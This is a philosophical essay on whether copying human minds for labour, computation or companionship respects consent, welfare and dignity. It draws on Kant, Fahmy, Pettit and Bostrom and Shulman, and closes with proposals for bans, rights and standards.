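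Kleingeld answers that a master who takes a willing slave adopts, at that moment, the principle of using her whether or not she goes on consenting. Fahmy (2022), in *Never Merely as a Means*, gives a more general answer, based on the legal theorist Victor Tadros's distinction between two kinds of duty. A person's consent can release others from a consent-sensitive duty, such as the duty not to take that person's car. A consent-insensitive duty holds whatever the person agrees to. Fahmy argues that X uses Y merely as a means if and only if, in using Y as a means, X violates a duty of either kind that X owes to Y.

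This answers the earlier counterexamples. The passer-by owes the jogger help, not abstention, and people in the street probably have no claim against someone who notices their coats. But it means we need to know what people owe each other before we can tell who is merely using whom. Fahmy accepts this, and thinks it was a mistake to expect a single example about a loan to provide a test for every case.

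Fahmy borrows another idea from Tadros to identify duties that consent can't remove. If it would be wrong for me to do something to myself for some goal, my consent doesn't make it right for you to do it to me for that kind of goal. Kant thought that people have duties not to kill themselves and not to be servile. Fahmy infers that we may not kill people merely to achieve an optional goal of our own, or treat them as our inferiors, even if they agree.

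On this view, the company may not delete a copy on the thirtieth day to save money, even with her free and informed consent. The case of the hospice with failing computers is less clear. Kant asked, but did not answer, whether a man with rabies did wrong by killing himself before he went mad and harmed others. Fahmy takes this as a sign that Kant's ethics might permit some assisted deaths when a person is about to lose the capacities that give them dignity. A patient's copy in the hospice might be in a comparable position, but the translator's copy is not, because only the company's schedule threatens her.

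This won't persuade anyone who doubts that we have duties to ourselves. Many people think a competent adult may end her life for reasons of her own, and they would need a different argument against letting the company help. But on Fahmy's account, companies that only want labour can also act wrongly. A contract that requires copies to put up with daily humiliation would violate the duty of respect, however many of them signed it.

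Fahmy also distinguishes consent that someone shouldn't give from consent that has no effect. If you lend your car to a swindler, you may be doing wrong, but the swindler hasn't stolen it. Similarly, the translator may be wrong to let the company make people it plans to delete, but because she agreed, the company hasn't stolen the scan.

### Whether the translator's signature binds her copies

If the translator signs the contract with full understanding, each copy will remember signing it. But the translator receives the fee, while the copy has to do the work and face deletion.

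The company could argue that the copy *is* the translator, so the signature is her own. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, give this argument some support. They draw on Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness, meaning links of memory, belief, desire and character. Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller, destroys her body and builds an exact replica somewhere else. He thought this would be about as good as ordinary survival. Karpus and Strasser conclude that a replica that kept someone's whole psychology would extend that person almost entirely. A copy who has just woken up seems to be such a replica.

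But this doesn't give the company the consent it needs. The translator is very closely connected to the woman who took a new job last week, and she may still resign today. Even Kant's servants could end their contracts. If the copy is the person who signed, she can change her mind, and if she is somebody else, she never agreed. Either way, the company may not use her against her will, whatever the solution to the problem of personal identity.

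The company might reply that people who break contracts should at least pay for the damage. Perhaps they should, and courts do sometimes order employees who walk out to pay compensation, though they rarely order them back to work. But the copy has no money, and the translator received the fee, so if anyone owes the company a refund, it is the translator.

A comparison with promises to oneself doesn't help the company either. The person who receives a promise can normally release the person who made it, so someone who makes a promise to herself seems able to escape it whenever she likes. As Fahmy explains, Kant saw a similar problem with duties to oneself, since they wouldn't bind us if we could release ourselves from them. He still thought such duties exist, but they protect a person's dignity. It would be strange to include among them a duty to finish thirty days of translation because one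 once intended to. If the translator resolved before the scan that her copies would finish the month, a copy could drop that resolution as easily as the translator could drop a plan to run before breakfast.

Advance directives look more promising because they let earlier decisions govern later treatment. A patient might instruct doctors not to restart her heart if it stops. But such instructions are meant for a time when she can't decide for herself. If she is awake, understands her situation and asks for treatment, no sensible doctor would refuse because of a form she signed earlier. A copy can likewise decide for herself from her first day. She also knows what it is like to be the one who doesn't go home, which the translator could only imagine when she signed.

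The remaining possibility is that the translator agreed on the copy's behalf, as a parent agrees to a child's operation. We normally allow this when the other person can't decide, and we expect the decision to serve that person's interests. The translator knows the copy's tastes better than any parent knows a child's, but she has a serious conflict of interest because the company is paying her to accept burdens that other people will bear. A hospital would be suspicious of a guardian who was paid for each risky procedure he approved.

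Some people in the translator's position would expect to wake up as one of the copies, which would give them a strong reason to read the contract carefully. Others would be confident of going home, and that confidence would make them worse guardians of the copies' interests. Even the careful signer isn't taking an ordinary gamble, in which she might lose, because the plan guarantees that a thousand people will remember signing and then not go home.

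The translator's agreement still permits the company to scan her, and perhaps to wake a copy who remembers consenting and ask whether she still does. Nobody can ask a copy beforehand whether she wants to be woken, so someone else has to make that decision. Once she is awake she can be asked, so nobody has that excuse for making other decisions without her.

### One refusal in a thousand

Even if each copy has only a 0.1 percent chance of refusing, the company should expect one refusal among 1,000 copies. It may still think that asking them is a formality, because it chose someone who likes the work and has read the terms.

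The chance that a company faces any refusal depends on whether the copies decide independently. If each of a thousand copies has a 99.9 percent chance of consenting and they decide independently, the chance that all of them consent is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. There is about a 63 percent chance that at least one refuses, but only about a 0.06 percent chance that more than five do. If they all decide alike, there is a 99.9 percent chance that nobody refuses and a 0.1 percent chance that everybody does. The expected number of refusals is one in both cases, but a company that has to support anyone who refuses would need to plan for them differently. If the copies all decide alike, it would probably have nobody to support, but it would have to be ready to support all thousand.

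Real copies would probably fall somewhere in between. If the company woke them all from the same scan, in identical virtual rooms, and asked them the question in the same words, they might well give the same answer for the same reasons. A thousand yeses would then be little better than one as evidence that the terms were acceptable. By the third week the copies would have had different texts and moods, so their answers would be better evidence. They would also have had more chances to say no. If each copy still at work had a 0.1 percent chance of quitting each day, about 30 of the thousand would quit within the month.

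None of this allows the company to ask only a sample of the copies. A survey of a hundred copies can provide information, but the company needs permission, and 999 copies can't give it on behalf of the last one. The sample wouldn't be very informative either, because if the copies decided independently, the first hundred would all agree about 90 percent of the time.

The company could also misuse the copies' similarity. It could run one copy after another through the first five minutes, changing the wording, the lighting or the supposed time of day, until it found the version in which she always said yes. Then it could give all thousand copies that version. Kleingeld doesn't count consent that results from manipulation as genuine, and this looks like manipulation even if everything the company said was true, because the company would have searched for the conditions under which she doesn't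 resist. Knowing her answer in advance wouldn't by itself be a problem, since you may know that a friend will agree to help you move house.

### What a real chance to refuse requires

To ask each copy properly, a company would first have to tell her that she is a copy, how many others there are, who has the fee and what will happen on the thirtieth day. It would also have to give her time, because someone who has just learned that her sister has another sister with the same memories is in no state to approve a contract.

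The copy's refusal must then prevent the use. If the company deletes anyone who refuses and starts another copy from the scan, it will soon have a thousand willing workers, but only because it has killed those who refused. The company might deny that this is coercion because, on one common view, coercing someone means threatening to make her worse off than if she had never dealt with you, and without the company the copy would not exist. But a man who pulled a stranger out of a river and kept him as a servant could make much the same defense, since the stranger would have drowned without him.

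A copy who refuses also needs somewhere to go, because unlike an employee who can walk out of the building, she is still on her employer's computer after she resigns. Ideally, she could move to a machine run by somebody with no interest in her work, and the company would have set aside money for this before waking her. Otherwise the company could turn down her surroundings, cut off her calls or run her very slowly, and she might reasonably decide that translation was the better option. An outside body would probably have to hold the money and check that no refusals had disappeared, since the company would have a motive to lose the records.

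She would also need to be able to leave later, since a copy who says yes on the first day may feel differently on the twentieth. The company could still ask for notice or withhold a bonus for unfinished work, as employers do, but it could not treat her first answer as consent to the whole month.

These demands go well beyond a signature, but they mostly follow from what the consent accounts already require. O'Neill asks whether the copy can stop the use by refusing, and Kleingeld asks whether the company would accept the refusal on principle. If Fahmy is right, meeting all these demands still wouldn't permit the company to delete a copy who agreed to be deleted.

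### Copying someone who never agreed

Now suppose the company scans the translator during a hospital appointment without telling her. It has done something to her body, needed her to be there and given her no chance to object, so this is a fairly clear case of using her merely as a means. It is less clear whether a second company that buys the file and never meets her uses *her* at all, since it takes only information.

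The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether using someone's cells, or data about their social media activity, counts as using that person. If it does, Kant's prohibition on merely using people applies to much of what biobanks and technology companies do. The example of the coats suggests that learning from people without asking is often innocent. But Kant counted attacks on people's property as merely using them, and Fahmy points out that a thief who takes a bag from an unlocked car may never think about its owner. Like the thief, the second company could be merely using the translator, even though it has no interest in the translator as a person.

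A more useful question is what the company owes her. A scan detailed enough to make a copy would contain everything she remembers, including whatever she has never told anyone. Karpus and Strasser describe a case in which much less data revealed a great deal. A Berlin artists' collective called Laokoon obtained five years of a woman's anonymised Google searches, with her consent, and reconstructed her life from them for a film in which an actress played her. When the two met, the woman found the reconstruction strikingly accurate, down to how she had felt at various times. She ended the meeting because her memories were getting mixed up with the actress's version. Karpus and Strasser argue that if a replica extends someone's personhood, or just passes parts of it to others, that person may have a stronger claim to control the data than privacy alone would give.

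For digital duplicates, which imitate people without necessarily having minds, the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have proposed a principle that most people could accept whatever their moral theory. Making and using a duplicate is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The person it imitates gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
2. It does at least some good.
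3. People who deal with it know that it is a duplicate.
4. Somebody takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
5. The situation doesn't call for the real person to be present, as an evening's conversation with one's spouse presumably does.

Danaher and Nyholm meant these conditions to be jointly sufficient, and they allow that a duplicate might sometimes be permissible without meeting all of them. To give proper consent, they say, the person should know who is making the duplicate and why, be able to try it out and veto it before anyone else uses it, and be able to withdraw consent at any time. For people who died without agreeing, they suggest a waiting period something like copyright's, which often lasts about 70 years after death.

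DigiDan seems to be one duplicate that meets the conditions. It is a language model that Anna Strasser and colleagues trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Even experts found it difficult to tell its answers from his. Dennett agreed to the project on the understanding that nobody else would have access to DigiDan and that it would not outlive him. He died in 2024, and the team deleted it as agreed.

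If DigiDan had been a copy of Dennett's mind, keeping that agreement would have meant killing someone because someone else had died. Several of the conditions also change when the duplicate is a person. A kill switch, which is one way to reduce the risks of a rogue duplicate, would threaten a copy's life. Danaher and Nyholm mention that duplicates could take over boring or dangerous tasks, but a copy would suffer the boredom or face the danger herself. She would also need to be told what she was, which is unnecessary for a chatbot. Most importantly, the consent condition protects only the person imitated, and a copy would need the same protections, including the right to withdraw.

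The two people's rights can conflict. If the translator discovers that the company scanned her in secret, she can demand that it erase the file, pay her and make no more copies. Nobody is living in the file, so erasing it kills no one. But she can't demand that the company delete the copies who are already awake. Cloning provides a close parallel. If someone stole a cell from a woman and grew a child from it, he would have wronged her badly, but nobody would think this gave her the right to have the child killed.

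The copies' consent can't excuse what the company did to the translator. A copy made from the secret scan remembers walking into the hospital but not agreeing to be copied. She might decide she likes the job anyway, and if she can really refuse it, the company may employ her. But she can't forgive the theft on the translator's behalf, even though she remembers being the woman on the examination table.

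## What dignity forbids when copies consent and live well

In a reformed version of the translation company, the translator agreed to the scan, each copy has a real chance to refuse, and an independent host will run any who refuse or resign. Copies who take the job earn a wage and keep running for as long as they like. All thousand accept, and their lives go well. The sceptics' rule condemns copying only for missing consent or bad lives, so under that rule nobody has a complaint. If dignity matters independently of consent and welfare, it must explain some wrong that remains in this case.

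In a harder version of the case, the copies know they could live for decades with the independent host, but each freely agrees to let the company delete her after thirty days. Perhaps she doesn't think her deletion matters much when 999 others are so like her. Some sceptics would call a life cut that short a bad one, whatever she thinks of it, while others would let her decide.

### Whether one copy can stand in for another

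For Kant, something with dignity, unlike something with a price, has no equivalent. The company has what looks like an equivalent of every copy on file. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that a deleted digital mind can be replaced immediately with a fully developed one, whereas humans need nine months to produce "a drooling baby". They expect economic pressure towards frequently erasing "obsolete" minds.

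*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) predicts that cheap copying would also change attitudes. Players value lives in a game less than real ones, partly because they can reset the game, and people who could easily create intelligent individuals might likewise come to see each one as disposable. This prediction about attitudes doesn't show that copies are worth less.

A related worry is that duplication makes the original person less valuable. Danaher and Nyholm (2024), in *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem*, consider this worry about software that imitates people. They distinguish instrumental scarcity, a person's inability to serve very many ends at once, from intrinsic scarcity, the uniqueness of a person's identity and experiences. Duplicates may reduce instrumental scarcity, and the effects on a person's value vary widely. They think duplicates do not reduce intrinsic scarcity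 and might even increase it. *There is No Scarcity Problem* (2024) replies that the supposed threat to people's value is unsupported.

Part of the reassurance doesn't carry over to copied minds, because it depends on software being unable to duplicate anyone's conscious perspective, and a copied mind would have one. But *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) quotes an example from Danaher and Nyholm that still applies. An identical twin joined to you for life would see and experience many of the same things, but could not replace you if you died. Likewise, copying makes the translator's skill plentiful, but each copy still has only her own life. If the company deletes one copy, the copy in the next virtual room doesn't start to have her experiences.

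The company can therefore make a mistake that never shows up in its accounts. Suppose a computer fails on the tenth day and destroys a copy, but the company starts another from the scan and the customers get their translations on time. Managers who think they have lost only a few dollars' worth of work are wrong, because someone has died. A sceptic can still explain most of what matters here by pointing out that the copy probably wouldn't have agreed to run without a backup if she had known the risk, and that she lost a life she was enjoying.

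The sceptic has more trouble with the harder version. The thousand copies' months add up to one life of about 82 years, so if every day is equally pleasant, total pleasure gives no reason to prefer either plan. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if death is bad in itself, and not only because of the future it takes away, rapid turnover means more of that badness for each year lived. The company's plan involves a thousand deaths and the alternative only one. Bradley and Saad add that death would deprive a digital person of much more if she could otherwise live indefinitely. Both arguments are reasons to let copies live longer, and neither relies on dignity.

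A copy might not mind being deleted. If this is because she imagines that she will wake up as one of the others, she has misunderstood the offer and her consent isn't informed. But she might understand it perfectly and simply regard herself as one of a set. If Fahmy is right that some duties survive consent, the company still must not delete her to save money. A sceptic who leaves the decision to her has to say that it may. The two views disagree here, and it is at least plausible that the company should refuse to delete her. But this is an objection to deleting her for that reason, and gives no reason against making her.

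### Living on somebody else's machine

The Romans used the word *dominatio* for a master's relationship to a slave, and a slave with an indulgent master was still a slave. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defends a modern version of this idea. One agent dominates another if it has the power to interfere more or less at will in the other's choices, even if it never does. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. In Pettit's example, an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government lets the worker speak freely at election time, but the worker still depends on the employer's will.

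A company that runs a copy on its own computers has this power to an extraordinary degree. It can fake a message from her sister, or run her so slowly that the sister grows old between conversations. It can change what she wants overnight, which no Roman master could do to a slave. *Friendly AI will still be our master* uses Pettit's earlier work to argue that a benevolent superintelligence would make human beings unfree, much as kind owners dominate their pets. The same reasoning applies when human beings own the machine and the copy lives on it.

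This complaint doesn't depend on her welfare. Pettit allows that someone can be dominated without knowing it and find out only afterwards. It also doesn't seem to depend on her consent, since agreeing to live in someone's power doesn't remove that power. Pettit's idea of freedom is close to what opponents of cloning call dignity. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose rival theory Pettit discusses, tends to group Kantians with republicans like Pettit.

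A sceptic will answer that consent isn't valid if the company could punish a refusal, so the company has to offer the copy a way out, and then it no longer dominates her. That is true of the reformed company, which has arranged an independent host. But another owner could control the machine completely and still, on principle, respect any refusal. Kleingeld's account of consent looks at the user's reasoning, so it implies that this owner isn't using the copy merely as a means, even though the owner still dominates her on Pettit's account.

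Pettit's verdict is more convincing here, because the owner could die or sell the business. The sceptic can call that a risk to the copy's future welfare, and is partly right. But even if the owner lives for ever and never changes, the copy can do only what the owner is willing to let her do. It is hard to judge whether that is a serious wrong in itself when the owner is certain to behave well, because we have no experience of such owners.

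Kolodny would be more lenient. He objects to subordination, in which one person ranks below another, and thinks it exists only if the people involved register the difference in power. A manager might undo it by refusing to use or endorse that power. He also thinks nobody can rank below a collective body, so the copy couldn't be subordinate to the company itself. He accepts that being subject to alien power may be objectionable too, but finds subordination more obviously wrong. His view gives a copy little protection if the management changes.

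Pettit asks only whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, not whether they are completely insulated from others. He thinks social norms can sometimes provide enough security without the law. A dialysis patient depends on a hospital to stay alive, but the staff can't withdraw treatment on a whim. If courts and an independent host gave a copy similar protection, she would have little to complain of. The objection is to unchecked power over copies, and a government could put checks on that power without banning copying.

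### What the practice teaches other people

The President's Council on Bioethics feared that permitting any cloning would lead a society to think of children as manufactured goods. Copying for use could lead people to believe something worse, that they can order a person when they need one. This objection applies even if every copy is happy and willing.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) think it is acceptable for a well-off digital actor to play a character in pain, as human actors do, but briefly note that someone might object "on the basis of dignity or symbolism" to the appearance of deliberately inflicted suffering. The objection looks weak if nobody suffers and nobody in the audience behaves worse afterwards, since few people think that a contented actor wrongs anyone by playing King Lear.

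The dignity objection is stronger if the practice changes how people behave. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues warn in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) that social AI might encourage unrealistic expectations that spill over into human relationships. They are writing about systems that probably have no conscious experience, and people who got used to having real persons available on demand might learn a worse lesson. But if they then treated their colleagues or spouses badly, a sceptic could count the harm to those people without mentioning dignity.

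The lesson would also depend on the terms. People who worked beside copies that could resign and sue might come to take persons more seriously, wherever they run. The copy herself also has no complaint under this argument, so it is an odd way to explain how anyone has wronged her. The original translator may have a complaint, since she could reasonably feel insulted to find herself listed in a catalogue at $40 a month, with a discount for a hundred, even though she agreed to the copying. But an insult is a weak reason to ban something that a thousand people are glad to do.

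### Labour

The consent-and-welfare rule allows the reformed company to employ its copies, but competition would make it hard to stay reformed. Econlib (2016) discussed a future "Age of Em", in which employers copy brains for work. It argued that, without moral or legal barriers, self-interested employers could choose slavery, because they could select docile brains to copy. It said the only selfish reason not to enslave the workers is that employers don't know exactly what each worker can do. A company that has already run one copy for a month knows fairly well what its copies can do.

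Bostrom and Shulman reason mostly from interests and institutions, but they don't think consent is enough. They hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should put it to work without that consent. But they warn that consent may fail to protect even minds as capable as human adults, especially if an unusually compliant individual can copy itself to form "an enormous exploited underclass".

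Suppose one translator in 10,000 would cheerfully work for the cost of running her. Ordinarily she takes one job, but if she can copy herself, she can take all of them, and the other 9,999 have to match her terms or leave the profession. Every copy has agreed to this and may be content. Shulman and Bostrom think unrestricted copying could push wages down to the cost of running a machine, which may be too little for a human to live on.

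Dignity adds little to the objection to low wages. It seems right that nobody should be able to buy a person that cheaply, as a defender of dignity would say, but minimum wage laws already stop workers from undercutting one another, and those laws are usually justified by the workers' own interests. The cheerful translator's consent can't settle the matter because her agreement affects everyone she competes with.

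Dignity adds more on deletion, because it would stop the company from accepting a copy's offer to die to save the company money. The company could store her instead at very little cost. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers of today's most advanced AI systems store enough information to reconstruct them later, preferably the full state of each system when it stops. They suggest spending about 0.1 percent of the cost of running a system on this. At that rate, a company that spent $1,000 running a copy for a month would set aside a dollar to store her. She wouldn't be living while stored, and perhaps nobody would ever run her again, but storage keeps that possible. She might not care whether the company spends the dollar, but it is hard to think of a good reason for the company to refuse.

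### Computation

A mind could also work as one component of a larger machine. A system that checks public notices, for example, might use a person's judgement to decide whether a sentence sounds rude. It would start a copy of the translator from a saved state, show her the sentence, record her answer and reset her. Each run would last five minutes, with 10,000 runs a day.

On average about 35 copies are running at any moment, and together they live through nearly 35 days in every 24 hours, but none of them remembers more than five minutes of it. An inspector who went by the clock could also underestimate how long each copy's life feels, because Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, five minutes of clock time would feel to the copy like about three and a half days.

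The company could get consent by spending a week explaining the work to a copy, letting her agree, and saving her state just afterwards. Every run would then begin with a copy who has just agreed and can still refuse. If the five minutes are pleasant, the consent-and-welfare rule seems to permit the arrangement.

People usually learn what a job is like by doing it and then decide whether to stay, but the reset erases whatever might have changed her mind. The company could let one copy do a thousand runs with her memory intact and then ask whether she would recommend the job. Bostrom and Shulman propose a similar check on changes to a digital mind, in which an earlier saved state observes the effects and approves or vetoes the changes. If the experienced copy approved, a sceptic would have little left to object to.

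It is harder to decide whether the resets kill anyone. Some sedatives leave patients awake during a procedure but unable to remember it, and nobody thinks the patient who was awake has died. Bradley and Saad allow that a person may survive memory erasure, while deleting a copy entirely leaves no remnant of her. One copy who is repeatedly reset might be like the sedated patient. But on any ordinary view of what a person is, 35 copies running at once can't all be forgotten moments in a single continuous life. In a footnote, Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one.

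A programmer who calls a process disposable usually means that stopping it loses nothing important. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a research programme on AI personality clones, suggests that the word may become a moral claim instead of a description of a system's architecture somewhere between a service with no memory and an individual with an open future. If each run of the translator's copy is a separate person, the copy is well past that point.

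Resetting a mind isn't always degrading. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital inspector who searches a private computer for criminal activity, reports what it finds and then discards its memories so nothing private leaks. A copy of the translator might be proud to do this, because she would understand the purpose of the search and her report might free somebody. By contrast, the copy who judges rudeness sees a sentence with no context and disappears before she can find out what happened to it.

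Dignity adds an objection to creating a person who never gets to do anything with her life except supply one answer. She can't make a friend, finish a thought that takes an hour, or change her mind about anything important. This objection is hard to reduce to a lack of consent, since she agreed, or to bad experiences, since she had none. A sceptic could say her welfare is still the problem, because a five-minute life is too short to be a good one, but then "welfare" is starting to include having a life of one's own, which is much of what people mean by dignity.

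The objection is persuasive if the runs are separate persons. If they are instead episodes in the life of someone who continues elsewhere, she merely has an unusual job that she can't remember. Nobody knows which is true, so the company would be gambling on a question about personal identity 10,000 times a day. For this task the gamble would also be pointless, because ordinary software can already judge whether a sentence sounds rude.

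### Companionship

The widow who has her husband copied wants somebody to love her back, which a chatbot can't do. Voinea and colleagues argue that a relationship is valuable for its own sake only if both partners consciously experience it together, usually building up shared memories. A chatbot can tell jokes in a dead man's style and help his wife preserve her memories, but it doesn't experience the conversation. The copied husband does, and he and the widow can make new memories together, though it is debatable whether he shares the old ones or only remembers another man's.

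A widow might make a copy of her late husband in the hope of more years together. If the copy knows what he is, wants to stay and is happy, the consent-and-welfare rule permits the arrangement. Someone might object that she has treated her husband as replaceable, but widows also remarry, sometimes to men who remind everyone of their first husbands. She may owe it to the copy to notice when he starts to differ from the man she married, but it would be harsh to say that she wrongs him by making him for this reason.

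Her power over him is a better reason for concern. If she pays for the computer, she can pause him in the middle of an argument. Perhaps she never would, but the law once gave husbands control of most of their wives' property, and the kindness of many husbands didn't make that law acceptable. Her power also makes his affection harder to trust, since neither of them can be sure he would stay if he had anywhere else to go. Dignity, or freedom in Pettit's sense, would require a host she doesn't control and enough money to pay for it. That requirement seems clearly right, and if he really wants to stay, they would lose only the hosting fee.

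A company might instead copy a warm and funny man 10,000 times and sell each copy's companionship to a different customer. Some customers would presumably be satisfied with a willing servant. Others would want a companion who could leave, because affection from someone who can't leave doesn't seem real. To please these customers, the company would have to make minds that want freedom, and it would then have a motive to give those minds only the appearance of freedom.

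Earp and colleagues call people's relationships with AI systems "layered", because the provider stands between the person and the AI and shapes how they interact. If the companion is a copied person, this could put him in an impossible position. When a customer stops seeing her friends, a good companion would tell her to go out more, but the company would prefer her to renew her subscription. The company can pay him to turn up, as an agency pays a carer, but it shouldn't be able to punish him for giving honest advice or for losing his fondness for her. The consent rule already implies much of this, since he has to be able to stop.

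The two rules give different answers again when a customer cancels. Her companion may be heartbroken and ask the company to delete him. He is an adult, he means it, and deletion might spare him a good deal of misery. A sceptic could say that nobody should rely on consent given in the first week of grief. If he still asked a year later, both sceptics and defenders of dignity would disagree among themselves. But the company is the wrong party to decide, since it caused his attachment and would save the cost of running him if it deleted him.

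None of this applies to companion software without a mind. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating each such duplicate as a tool for a specific context and judging it by harm and proportionality. That is sensible for a chatbot. But customers might not be able to tell a chatbot from a copied mind by talking to it, and a law that classed both as tools would leave the copy with no protection.

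The table assumes that the copies are persons.

| Use | What consent and welfare permit | What dignity adds | Is the addition plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Employing copies who can resign | No deleting a willing copy to save money | Yes, and storing her is cheap |
| Computation | Short, pleasant runs that she approved beforehand | No lives that consist only of a task and a reset | Yes, if each run is a separate person |
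| Companionship | Copies who want to stay | Neither the partner nor the seller may control whether the copy keeps running | Yes, though freedom explains it as well |

### A ban, rights or standards

European law bans reproductive cloning without exceptions, and a government could do the same for mind copying. A ban would be easier to enforce than rules about private machines, and it would avoid having to decide how to divide votes among copies. But it would also forbid the hospice copy and the reformed company, even though the objections to those two are weak. Nor would it help copies made illegally, who would still need a legal status and somewhere to live.

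The case for narrower bans is stronger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests considering a ban on attempts to simulate any living person without their consent. A government could also ban using copied people as components that a system resets, at least until there is some agreement about whether the resets kill anyone. Few people would lose anything they badly need under either ban.

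Consent and welfare standards would permit much more. Besides informed consent, Bostrom and Shulman would require that digital minds be likely to approve of having been created. They would also have creators avoid making miserable minds, even ones that would approve, because a creator could engineer the approval. They want inspectors with access to private computers and something like child protection services. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a creator might have to post a bond large enough to meet the new minds' needs, or share a single vote with any duplicates. These proposals would greatly restrict copying without appealing to dignity, though in 2023 the two thought it premature to call for government regulation.

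A system of standards could still leave a copy in her owner's power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes that sentient digital minds should be able to express their interests, refuse tasks for good reasons, and express a desire to leave their circumstances. But a copy who can only express that desire may stay where she is unless someone else is obliged to move her.

Even when copies consent and live well, there is a case for a few rights that no contract can remove. A copy should be able to move to an independent host, and nobody should be able to edit her, slow her down or delete her for their own convenience, whatever she signed. These rights needn't stop her from staying in a job she likes or ending her own life, but they would stop her from selling an employer the right to end it. Labour law already works this way in part, since a worker can stay in a job for forty years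 but can't sign away the right to quit.

One drawback of such rights is that some copies would resent losing a bargain they wanted to make. Another is that hosting everyone who leaves would be expensive, which is a good reason to require the bond before anyone wakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that some rights could make it easier for digital people to take power, by giving them more of it legitimately. A legislature can grant a right to leave an employer without granting a right to vote, which carries much more of that risk.
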